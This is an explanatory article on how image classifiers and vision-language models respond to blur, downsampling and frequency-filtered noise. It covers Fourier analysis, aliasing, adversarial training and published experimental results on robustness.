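# How image classifiers respond to blur, downsampling and filtering, and what this shows about brittle features

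## Coarse and fine detail in an image, and what a classifier does with it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog, truck or teapot. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the good ones are very accurate on ordinary photographs. But a network's answer may change if a photograph of a dog is slightly blurred, shrunk and enlarged again, or overlaid with a faint ripple of noise, even though a person would still see the same dog. Researchers have concluded that this reliance on fine detail explains why attackers can fool classifiers with changes that nobody notices, and that it also makes it possible to tell which pictures a network learned from. Judging either conclusion requires a precise definition of "fine detail", which signal processing provides.

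### Classifiers and their data

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), and returns a probability for every class on its list. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and the probability it assigns to a class is its confidence in that class. A network can assign 99 percent confidence to a wrong answer. Because confidence varies continuously, a mild blur can change it without changing the prediction.

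Most networks in this field have one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters, a few pixels wide, across the picture and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. It stacks many of these layers and shrinks the grid of results along the way, so later layers respond to larger regions of the picture. The ResNet family is the one most often tested. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the patches at every layer.

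Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The standard version of ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them as input at 224 by 224 pixels. An ImageNet image therefore has about fifty times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the finest detail in a CIFAR-10 image would be fairly coarse in an ImageNet image.

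### Splitting an image by frequency

A row of four pixels might have brightness [12, 8, 6, 2]. Averaging the pixels in pairs and writing each average twice gives the coarse part of the row, [10, 10, 4, 4], which has a bright left half and a dark right half. Subtracting the coarse part from the original leaves the fine part, [2, -2, 2, -2], which alternates between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. Adding the two parts gives back the original row exactly.

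The split also divides up the row's variation. The mean brightness is 7, so the four pixels deviate from it by 5, 1, -1 and -5, and the squares of those deviations add up to 52. The coarse part deviates from the mean by 3, 3, -3 and -3, and those squares add up to 36. The squares of the fine part add up to 16. The two sums total 52 because the patterns are uncorrelated, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. Engineers call such a sum of squares the energy of a signal, so a little under a third of the energy here is fine detail.

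Spatial frequency puts a number on the difference. It counts how often brightness rises and falls across the image, in cycles per image. The coarse pattern above goes through one cycle and the fine pattern goes through two. (Averaging in pairs is the first step of a method called the Haar wavelet transform, and for most rows it gives a slightly different split from sorting by frequency. The two agree here because brightness drops by the same amount, 4, within each pair.)

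A whole image works the same way in two directions. Any image of M by N pixels is a sum of waves, each with its own direction and spacing, and the two-dimensional Fourier transform finds the waves. The formula that rebuilds the image from them, given in *NFIG* (2025) among many other places, is

I(x, y) = (1/MN) Σᵤ Σᵥ F(u, v) exp(2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

where I(x, y) is the brightness at a pixel, and u and v count the cycles across the width and the height. (Values of u above M/2 stand for slow waves running the opposite way, and likewise for v.) The wave with u = v = 0 is flat and holds the mean brightness. For the others, √(u² + v²) gives the frequency in cycles per image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number that carries two facts about its wave: the amplitude, which is how strong the wave is, and the phase, which is where its crests fall. Squared amplitudes add up across waves just as 36 and 16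 did.

A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light part and one for the dark, so a row of m pixels can hold frequencies only up to m/2, the Nyquist limit. This limit is 16 cycles for a CIFAR-10 image and 112 for an ImageNet image at the usual size. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that diagonal waves in the ImageNet image can reach √2 × 112, or about 158. These frequencies are measured in cycles per image, not per object, so a dog's fur has twice the frequency when the dog fills half the width of the frame as when it fills all of it.

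People rely more on phase than on amplitude to recognise a picture. A classic demonstration combines the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another, and people can still recognise the picture that supplied the phases but not the one that supplied the amplitudes. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) adapt this demonstration to CIFAR-10 in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*. Networks can also learn from phase alone. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), a ResNet-50 learned from images in which every amplitude was 1, and its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 6.8 percent. The energy in a frequency band is therefore a poor guide to how much of the picture's meaning the band carries.

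Most of the energy in a photograph is in its coarse detail. Researchers have known since the 1980s that the power of natural images (the squared amplitude) falls off with frequency f roughly as 1/f². In a typical measurement, from *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022), power averaged over 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels followed a slope close to -2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. Individual pictures vary, and *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) puts their amplitude slopes between -0.8 and -1.5, most often near -1.2, which means about -2.4 for power. The cause is less settled. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) attributes the pattern to photographs being collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law, while *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) reports a competing claim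 that the cause is objects hiding parts of one another.

The number of waves at frequency f grows in proportion to f, so if the power of each wave falls as 1/f², each doubling of frequency carries about the same total energy. In a 224-pixel image, the waves up to 32 cycles are only about 8 percent of all the waves up to 112 cycles. By this estimate they hold about 73 percent of the energy, excluding the mean, or 88 percent if the exponent is 2.4. The waves above 32 cycles are therefore numerous but individually weak.

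### Four ways to remove fine detail

Experimenters remove fine detail with several operations that sound interchangeable and are not.

The cleanest method is a hard-cutoff filter. A low-pass filter of this kind computes the image's Fourier transform, sets every wave above some frequency to zero, and transforms back. A high-pass filter removes the waves below the cutoff instead. Papers differ in the shape of the region they keep. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep a square block of frequencies, while Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep a circle of radius r. A square of width 24 and a circle of radius 12 reach equally far along the axes, but the square also lets through diagonal waves up to about 17 cycles. Sharp cutoffs also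 leave faint ripples beside strong edges. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki use a softer filter that multiplies the amplitude of a wave at frequency f by 1/(1 + (f/r)²ⁿ), so a wave at frequency r loses half its amplitude and n sets how steep the drop is.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ pixels. It has no cutoff frequency. A wave of frequency f, here measured in cycles per pixel, keeps the fraction exp(-2π²σ²f²) of its amplitude, so the blur weakens everything except constant brightness (f = 0) and nearly eliminates fine detail.

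Average pooling shrinks the image by dividing it into blocks and replacing each block with its mean. Restoration then enlarges the result to the original size so that the network can accept it. On the row of four pixels, pooling gives [10, 4] and restoration gives [10, 10, 4, 4]. The fine pattern is completely gone, but this is partly luck, because a two-pixel average exactly cancels a wave at the Nyquist limit. A wave at three quarters of that limit keeps about 38 percent of its amplitude, even though it is too fine for the smaller grid to represent.

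Plain subsampling does no averaging. It keeps every second pixel and throws the rest away, which turns [12, 8, 6, 2] into [12, 6].

This differs from the averaged result, [10, 4], by [2, 2]. The difference comes from the fine pattern [2, -2, 2, -2]. Keeping every second value of that pattern leaves only the 2s, so the fine detail now looks like a uniform brightening. This is aliasing, which *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) defines as high-frequency components becoming indistinguishable from low-frequency ones. The result also depends on which pixel the subsampling starts from. Starting from the second pixel instead of the first gives [8, 2], which lowers the mean from 9 to 5, while the true mean of the row is 7.

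The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur an image before subsampling it, and to blur more the more the image shrinks, but common software has not always done this. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compared image libraries and found that PIL widened its filter with the shrinking factor, while the default settings of OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not. In a test that shrank 300 face photographs and enlarged them again, the fixed-width filters recovered the originals less well, and at a factor of 64 they did hardly better than plain subsampling. If a network fails on an image described only as "downsampled", the cause may therefore be missing fine detail or false coarse structure, and readers can't tell which from that word alone.

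Aliasing also happens inside convolutional networks, because they repeatedly shrink their internal grids. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each block. With blocks of two, the row [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] becomes [0, 1, 0, 1]. If the row is shifted by one pixel, the output is [1, 1, 1, 1]. Adding a blur before the subsampling step changes the two outputs to [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are closer to each other. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving a picture by one pixel can drastically change a network's output. They also explain that blurring first only partly solves the problem, because the nonlinear steps in a network can create new fine detail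 after the blur.

Two reasonable methods of removing fine detail can differ widely in how much they remove. Wolff and colleagues either blurred 224-pixel images with a Gaussian of σ = 2.5 pixels or resized them to 64 by 64 and back. A 64-pixel grid holds at most 32 cycles, so an ideal resize removes only the detail above 32 cycles per image. The blur halves the amplitude at just under 17 cycles per image, which follows from dividing cycles per image by 224 to get cycles per pixel and applying the formula.

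| Frequency (cycles per image) | Amplitude left by the blur | Amplitude left by an ideal resize to 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 100% |
| 17 | 49% | 100% |
| 24 | 24% | 100% |
| 40 | 2% | 0% |

The blurred and resized images look much alike, and Wolff and colleagues correctly treat resizing as a form of low-pass filtering. But the blur removes much of the detail between roughly 15 and 30 cycles that an ideal resize keeps. Real resizing falls between the two because practical filters only approximate the ideal cutoff.

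### Corruptions, attacks and adversarial training

A common corruption is a degradation that nobody designed to cause errors, such as noise, blur, fog or lowered contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and score a network by its average performance across them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, show that training images from the web already include plenty of blur and compression damage, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer proves that a network trained on them can handle unfamiliar distortions. On six new and deliberately artificial distortions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

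An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker computes, for one image and one network, to cause a mistake. The attacker may choose any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 the usual limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Robustness here means accuracy in the worst case, rather than the average accuracy used for corruptions. Neither norm depends on spatial frequency, so brightening every pixel by 8/255 counts as the same size of change as adding a checkerboard of plus and minus 8/255. The size limit therefore would not explain a tendency for attacks to favour fine detail.

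Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a contest,

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for an image, y for its label, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. At each step the inner search looks for the most damaging permitted change, and the outer search adjusts the network to withstand it. Their CIFAR-10 network got 46 percent of attacked images right. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 later models, and the most robust of those on CIFAR-10 reached 75.28 percent at the 8/255 limit. Robustness has a price in ordinary accuracy. Compared with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design, the models in that survey lost 3.5 to 17.5 percentage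 points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

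## What happens when fine detail is removed

The simplest way to find out whether a classifier depends on fine detail is to take the detail away and see whether its answers change. The experimenter picks a cutoff frequency c, filters or downsamples every test image so that only frequencies up to c remain, runs the classifier on the results and counts the correct answers. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives a curve:

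A(c) = share of test images x for which the classifier gives T_c(x) the correct label

where T_c is the filtering operation. Average confidence in the correct class can take the place of accuracy, and it shows smaller effects. (Some researchers have proposed using the speed at which confidence falls to tell whether an image was in the training set.) A high-pass filter gives a second curve, for what the classifier can do when only the fine detail remains.

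### Filtering in training, in testing or in both

The experimenter also has to decide whether to filter the training images, and that decision changes what the accuracy means.

| Training images | Test images | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Filtered | Whether the remaining band contains enough information to tell the classes apart |
| Original | Filtered | How well an ordinary network manages without the missing band |
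| Filtered | Original | Whether what a network learns from one band still works on whole pictures |

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on severely filtered pictures and tested them on pictures filtered in the same way. When low-pass filtering had left little but globs of colour, accuracy was above 30 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 classes. When only fine detail was left, accuracy reached 50 percent, although the pictures looked almost blank without rescaling. Both low and high frequencies therefore contain a lot of information about the class, even though people can hardly see the high ones.

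Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images filtered to a single frequency band, then tested it on unfiltered images, where random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy.

| Cutoff radius | Test accuracy after training on coarse content | Test accuracy after training on fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

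At radius 12, the network trained on fine detail did no better than chance on the test pictures, even though it classified 98 percent of its own training images correctly. The 50 percent that Yin and colleagues found came from a different kind of test, in which the ImageNet networks were trained and tested on the same kind of picture. The CIFAR-10 network was trained without coarse content and then tested on pictures in which coarse content made up most of the energy. Wang and colleagues had also rescaled the filtered training images to the usual range of pixel values, so the fine detail was probably much fainter in the test pictures than in the training images. The test was easier for the network trained on coarse content, because putting the weak fine detail back changes a picture little.

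The table therefore shows that fine-detail patterns transfer badly to whole pictures. It can't show that the patterns contain no information, which would require testing on filtered pictures. The dataset also matters, because ImageNet pictures can hold much more fine detail than CIFAR-10 pictures.

One way to reduce the mismatch is to fill the empty band. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, did this with STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs in ten classes. They split each picture at 30 percent of the maximum frequency, kept one band, and replaced the other with the same band from a randomly chosen training picture. A training image might have the fine detail of a cat, the coarse colours of a ship and the label "cat". A ResNet-18 reached high training accuracy whichever band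 matched the label. But the network that had to rely on fine detail did poorly on validation pictures, while the one that relied on coarse content generalised better and was more robust to added noise.

This partly answers the objection to the CIFAR-10 result, because the fine-detail network was now trained on images with plenty of coarse content, and training rewarded ignoring it. The task is also harder, because the useful signal is mixed with a much stronger picture of something else. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, which a network can easily memorise. The fine-detail networks of Yin and colleagues learned from over a million pictures and did generalise to new ones, so the amount of data may matter as much as the frequency band. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), repeats the STL-10 experiment and also reports that CIFAR-10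 networks trained on pictures with stronger fine detail amplify small input changes more.

To find out how an ordinary network uses the fine detail in ordinary pictures, experimenters have to train it on unfiltered pictures and filter only the test pictures. Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 pictures for which a normally trained ResNet-18 correctly classified both the original and its fine detail alone, but misclassified the coarse version, even though a person would see almost no difference between the coarse version and the original. They selected these eight pictures, so the examples show that this can happen but not that it happens often.

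There is a further problem with reading reliance off a single filter. Bands work together, and the value of one depends on which others are present. Luo and colleagues deal with this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible team. The players here are frequency bands. The payoff v of a set of bands is the average log-probability that the classifier gives the correct label when it sees only those bands, minus what it gives when it sees none. With just a coarse band C and a fine band F, the value of the fine band is

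½[v(F) − v(∅)] + ½[v(C and F) − v(C)]

Suppose a classifier scores 1.0 with coarse content alone, 0.2 with fine detail alone and 2.0 with both. Removing the fine detail lowers the score by 1.0, which suggests that it provides half of the performance, but fine detail alone scores only 0.2. The Shapley value credits fine detail with 0.6, the average of these two figures, and coarse content with 1.4. Computing it for M bands requires 2^M filtered versions of every image. The method also still runs a fixed classifier on strange-looking images, so it has most of the problems described later.

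### Large models at low resolution

These networks are small by present standards. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) ran the removal test on ten foundation models in 66 versions, using 15 datasets. The models were trained on captioned images, in most cases hundreds of millions or billions, and they classify without further training. A model turns the picture into a list of numbers, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a vulture", and picks the phrase that matches best. Pathak and colleagues shrank each picture to 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels on a side and then enlarged it to the model's normal input size.

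The version they studied most closely, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, had these average accuracies over the 15 datasets. The second column follows from the Nyquist limit.

| Picture size in pixels | Highest frequency along each axis (cycles per image) | Accuracy | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 112 | 69.6% | 100% |
| 128 | 64 | 68.8% | 99% |
| 64 | 32 | 65.2% | 94% |
| 32 | 16 | 53.5% | 77% |
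| 16 | 8 | 28.1% | 40% |

Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels removes more than nine tenths of the waves that make it up, and this lowered the model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Most of the loss came at smaller sizes, where shrinking also removes much of what a person would call the object's shape. So a model of this kind uses fine detail, but it keeps most of its accuracy without the finest detail.

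Bigger models generally lost less accuracy at low resolution, and the versions of CLIP built on ResNets lost the most. The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than the quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B mostly did better than models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more image-caption pairs. The errors at low resolution were often sensible, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle.

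That kind of error suggests fine detail matters most when the classes look alike. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 types of aircraft. The researchers applied smoothing filters of various widths, and high-pass filters of the same widths, to 518-pixel pictures and measured how well a ResNet-18 classified the aircraft from the colour picture alone.

| Filter width in pixels | Accuracy after low-pass filter | Accuracy after high-pass filter |
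|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 54.5% |
| 9 | 56.7% | 50.2% |
| 17 | 31.7% | 46.5% |
| 51 | 14.8% | 43.8% |

A 17-pixel filter halved the accuracy, though it covers only about 3 percent of the picture's width. At the widest setting, the network did about three times as well with fine detail alone as with coarse content alone. By comparison, EVA kept 77 percent of its accuracy on 32-pixel pictures, where one pixel also covers about 3 percent of the width. This comparison is rough because the networks and filters differ. A better test would use the same photographs with coarse labels and then with fine ones. Still, the aircraft result makes sense, since two airliners may differ in a row of windows or the shape of an engine.

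The lightest blur raised accuracy by more than five points. Lu and colleagues attributed the gain to the removal of high-frequency noise that had interfered with learning.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

The vision-language models behind today's chatbots answer questions about pictures. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model of this type, Qwen3-VL-2B, relies mainly on coarse content or on coarse and fine content together. They filtered the pictures for 400 multiple-choice questions and recorded the smallest filter cutoff at which the model's answer to each question changed.

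With low-pass filters, the answers changed at lower cutoffs. Wani and colleagues take this as evidence of sensitivity to the loss of fine detail, but that is doubtful because a low cutoff removes nearly everything, so even a model that ignored fine detail would change its answers there. Other parts of the experiment are more convincing. Removing coarse content while keeping fine detail also changed answers, over a broad range of cutoffs. In the examples they plot, the margin (the gap in log-probability between the chosen answer and its nearest rival) shrank gradually, with no sign of one decisive frequency band. A changed answer is not always a new mistake, since the model was right on only about 62 percent of unaltered pictures in the same benchmark.

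Results of this sort depend heavily on the cutoff between coarse and fine detail. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) used pictures that combine the coarse content of one object with the fine detail of another, such as a shark and a clock. With the cutoff at 5 percent of the maximum frequency, every model named the fine-detail object at least 98.7 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the models named the coarse object 92.7 to 96.4 percent of the time, and at 15 percent they were split almost evenly between the two. (In a 224-pixel picture, these cutoffs would be about 6, 34 and 17 cycles.) The same model can therefore appear to rely entirely on fine detail or not at all, so a claim about which it relies on means little without the cutoff.

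The task matters just as much. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 165 of 170 diagrams exactly at half resolution, 1.2 percentage points below its score on the clean versions, a difference well within chance. Three models in *MM-OptBench* (2026), which had to set up optimisation problems from pictures, averaged 16.1 percent at full size, 15.6 percent at 0.6 times the width and height, and 2.4 percent at 0.2 times. On a harder visual benchmark in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 8.68 percent. Accuracy usually stays flat as resolution falls, then drops steeply once the detail that the task needs is smaller than a pixel or two.

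With commercial models, some fine detail is removed before the model receives the picture. Vohra and Xu (2026) measured this in *Know When to Zoom* with random five-character codes printed at different sizes. On a picture 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall. On a picture 8,000 pixels wide, the capitals had to be 12.0 pixels tall, because the service had shrunk the picture to fit its limits. Vohra and Xu checked this explanation by comparing two settings, one of which kept 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other. If shrinking alone explained the difference, the readable sizes should differ by the same factor. On the largest pictures, they differed by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on medium-sized pictures the factor was only about 1.55.

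Sending large photographs as up to nine overlapping tiles, along with a small overview, raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points on questions about small objects. In those cases, the models could use the fine detail but had not been receiving it. An experimenter who blurs a large picture before sending it to such a service may be removing detail that the service would have discarded anyway.

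### What else the filter changes

A drop in accuracy after filtering has several possible causes besides the loss of useful information.

Unfamiliarity is probably the most important reason accuracy falls. A network trained only on sharp photographs may fail on a blurred one even if the blurred picture contains all the evidence it needs. Pathak and colleagues roughly measured this effect. They froze a model's weights, added trainable numbers to its internal description of each patch, and trained these so that a low-resolution picture gave nearly the same output as the sharp original. This raised the average accuracy of one model, MetaCLIP-B/16, on 16-pixel pictures from 23.4 to 30.2 percent. The pictures contained the same information as before, so unfamiliarity accounted for at least those 6.8 points. It could account for more, since nobody knows how well the best possible adjustment would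 do.

Filters can also add detail. A network sensitive to faint repeating patterns may respond to the ripples that a hard cutoff leaves. Block averaging followed by copying adds sharp edges. In the earlier four-pixel example, copying turned the shrunken row [10, 4] into [10, 10, 4, 4], which has a sudden step of 6 that the original row did not have. Linear interpolation would give [10, 8.5, 5.5, 4], where no step is larger than 3. Across a whole picture, copying produces a grid of sharp edges, which adds fine detail to an image that was meant to have none.

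The choice of interpolation matters for downsampling as well. A label such as "bicubic" specifies only the shape of the weighting curve, not whether the software widened it enough to prevent aliasing.

The picture then has to be enlarged to the size that the model accepts. Enlarging 16 pixels to 224 stretches each one by a factor of 14, so a transformer with 16-pixel patches receives little more than one original pixel per patch, and almost every patch is a smooth blur of colour. This fits with two findings by Pathak and colleagues. The early layers of the EVA model changed more than the later ones at low resolution, and models with larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, generally did worse than their 224-pixel counterparts, which they suggest is due to the extra enlargement. Using software that fills in plausible detail during enlargement did not help the EVA model. In their comparison, five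 such programs lowered its accuracy on 16-pixel pictures from 25.0 percent to between 8.8 and 20.9 percent, so adding wrong fine detail reduced accuracy more than leaving it out.

Picture size can affect a model even when the content stays the same. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes a case in which adding white padding around a picture led Qwen2-VL-2B to spread its attention over the blank area and do worse. Comparing a model's results on large and small pictures may therefore partly measure the effect of how many patches it processes.

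The last problem is in the arithmetic. Experimenters often report the share of accuracy that survives, γ = A_low / A_full, where A_low and A_full are the accuracies on the shrunken and the full-size pictures. One model in the study by Pathak and colleagues got 2.7 percent of aircraft right at full size and 1 percent at 16 pixels. With 100 classes, 1 percent is pure guessing, yet γ comes out at 37 percent, among the highest scores for that dataset. Their corrected score is

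Γ = γ × (1 − exp(−200 × (A_full − 1/C)²))

where C is the number of classes. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for a model that does well at full size and close to 0 for one that was guessing from the start. It brings the aircraft score down from 37 to about 2 percent.

The correction accounts for full-size accuracy but not for guessing. Take a model that scores 60 percent on ten classes at full size and falls to 10 percent, the guessing rate, at low resolution. Its corrected score is still about 17 percent. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing would give 0. Guessing also keeps scores above zero on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked vision-language models to predict their own accuracy on blurred pictures. Most of the open models predicted too large a drop, often to zero, while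 their real accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the guessing rate. With four options, a model gets about a quarter of the questions right even when it can see nothing useful, so a curve that levels off there isn't evidence that any ability remains.

Blur can change how a network classifies images as well as how often it is right. It can increase shape bias, the tendency to rely on outline more than surface pattern. Wolff and colleagues found that low-pass filtering makes vision models behave more like people.

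### Aliasing inside the network

Aliasing also happens inside convolutional networks, so even with a perfect filter, it can be unclear why removing fine detail changes a network's answer. The detail may have been useful, or it may have been causing aliasing inside the network that stopped when the detail was removed.

When a layer keeps only every second value, it can turn a fine ripple into a steady signal that depends on the ripple's position. Take the row [12, 8, 12, 8, 12, 8, …] and a layer that subtracts from each pixel the one to its right, which gives [4, −4, 4, −4, …]. If the layer keeps every second value, it outputs [4, 4, 4, …], a steady signal that indicates a ripple. The next step in most networks sets negative values to zero, which changes nothing in this case. But if the picture moves by one pixel, the layer keeps [−4, −4, −4, …] instead, and the next step turns these values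 into zeros, so the signal disappears even though the ripple is still in the picture.

Azulay and Weiss found this kind of instability when they moved pictures by a single pixel. In Zhang's remedy, the layer computes the difference at every position, sets the negatives to zero to get [4, 0, 4, 0, …], averages neighbours, and only then discards every second value. The output is [2, 2, 2, …] wherever the picture starts. Zhang found that networks with this change classified pictures more consistently when the pictures moved, and were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

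In the example, the repaired layer still responds to the ripple. This kind of anti-aliasing stops the network from depending on exactly where fine detail falls on the pixel grid, but the network can still use that detail. If an anti-aliased network still fails a removal test, the position of detail on the grid is a less likely explanation, though the added blur doesn't rule it out. Aliasing also affects transformers, because they cut a picture into patches, which is a form of coarse sampling. Wani and colleagues cite earlier work that traces aliasing to this step.

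Aliasing outside the network, when a picture is resized, makes image-scaling attacks possible. An attacker who knows which pixels a resizer keeps can alter only those, so that the picture looks normal at full size but shows something else after shrinking. The fault is in the resizer, since the classifier may label the shrunken picture correctly. Smoothing the picture properly before shrinking it removes most of the opportunity for this attack.

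## What happens when noise is added at one frequency

Filtering removes information from a picture. An experimenter can instead leave the picture complete, add a faint pattern at one chosen frequency, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so they don't measure the same thing.

Adding noise at one frequency can change a classifier's output even when filtering out that frequency does not. Suppose a classifier receives the row of pixels [12, 8, 6, 2], whose fine part is [2, −2, 2, −2]. It computes a coarse score by adding the two left pixels and subtracting the two right ones, which gives 12. It computes a fine score by adding the first and third pixels and subtracting the second and fourth, which gives 8. It outputs "dog" if the sum of the two scores is positive. Filtering out the fine part lowers the sum from 20 to 12,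 so the output is still "dog". Adding the pattern [−6, 6, −6, 6] to the original row instead lowers the fine score from 8 to −16 and the sum to −4, so the output changes. This happens because added noise can supply false evidence for another class, whereas filtering can only remove evidence.

Filtering can also change an answer that added noise leaves the same. Suppose a different classifier detects fur and answers "dog" if the energy of the fine part is at least 10. The original row has an energy of 16, so the answer is "dog". Filtering reduces the energy to 0, which changes the answer. Adding [−6, 6, −6, 6] turns the fine part into [−4, 4, −4, 4], which has an energy of 64, so the answer is still "dog".

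The effect of an added wave also depends on its amplitude relative to what the image already contains at that frequency. The power of natural images falls with frequency f, roughly as 1/f², so a wave at 16 cycles per image typically has about a sixteenth of the amplitude of a wave at 1 cycle. Adding a wave of fixed amplitude may therefore barely change a photograph's coarse content but overwhelm its fine content. If a network fails when the added wave is fine, this shows that it responds to strong fine patterns, but not whether it needs the much weaker ones in ordinary photographs.

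### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of networks one frequency at a time. Their method, the Fourier heat map, has five steps:

1. Choose a frequency and draw the wave U that contains only that frequency, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed size v, which was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet.
3. For each test picture X, pick a sign r at random, either +1 or −1, and compute X + r·v·U. Each colour channel gets its own sign.
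4. Run the network on the altered pictures and record the share it gets wrong.
5. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates as a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The random sign matters because a wave can either strengthen or cancel the evidence in a picture, depending on its sign. In the first example above, adding [−6, 6, −6, 6] changes the answer, but adding [6, −6, 6, −6] makes the classifier more certain of "dog".

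These waves are faint but visible. A wave of size 4 spread over a CIFAR-10 picture changes a typical pixel by 0.125 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the ImageNet waves change a typical pixel by 0.07. Both changes are roughly four times the usual limits for adversarial perturbations, but a person can still easily recognise the object.

A normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to the waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues compared it with an adversarially trained network and with one trained on pictures with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Both kinds of training greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies, but made the network somewhat worse at the very lowest. Noise training had the same two effects on ImageNet. Some single waves reduced ImageNet networks' accuracy to below 30 percent, and at size 24 some reduced it to below 10 percent.

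A second test used random noise spread over a band of frequencies instead of a single wave. When the noise had at most one cycle in each direction, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the other two. When the noise was fine, it did far worse than them. Yin and colleagues concluded that both of the other training methods teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse content, which makes it more vulnerable to changes in the coarse content.

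### Noise, fog and contrast

This trade-off also appears with common corruptions. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues measured the accuracy of three such networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Corruption | Normal training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise, average of five severities | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
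| Glass blur, average of five severities | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.58% | 44.17% | 38.01% |
| Lowered contrast, highest severity | 85.66% | 55.29% | 19.36% |

Both special kinds of training raise average accuracy across all the corruptions, to 80.9 and 81.2 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for normal training. But on severe contrast changes, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 30 points and noise training lowers it by 66.

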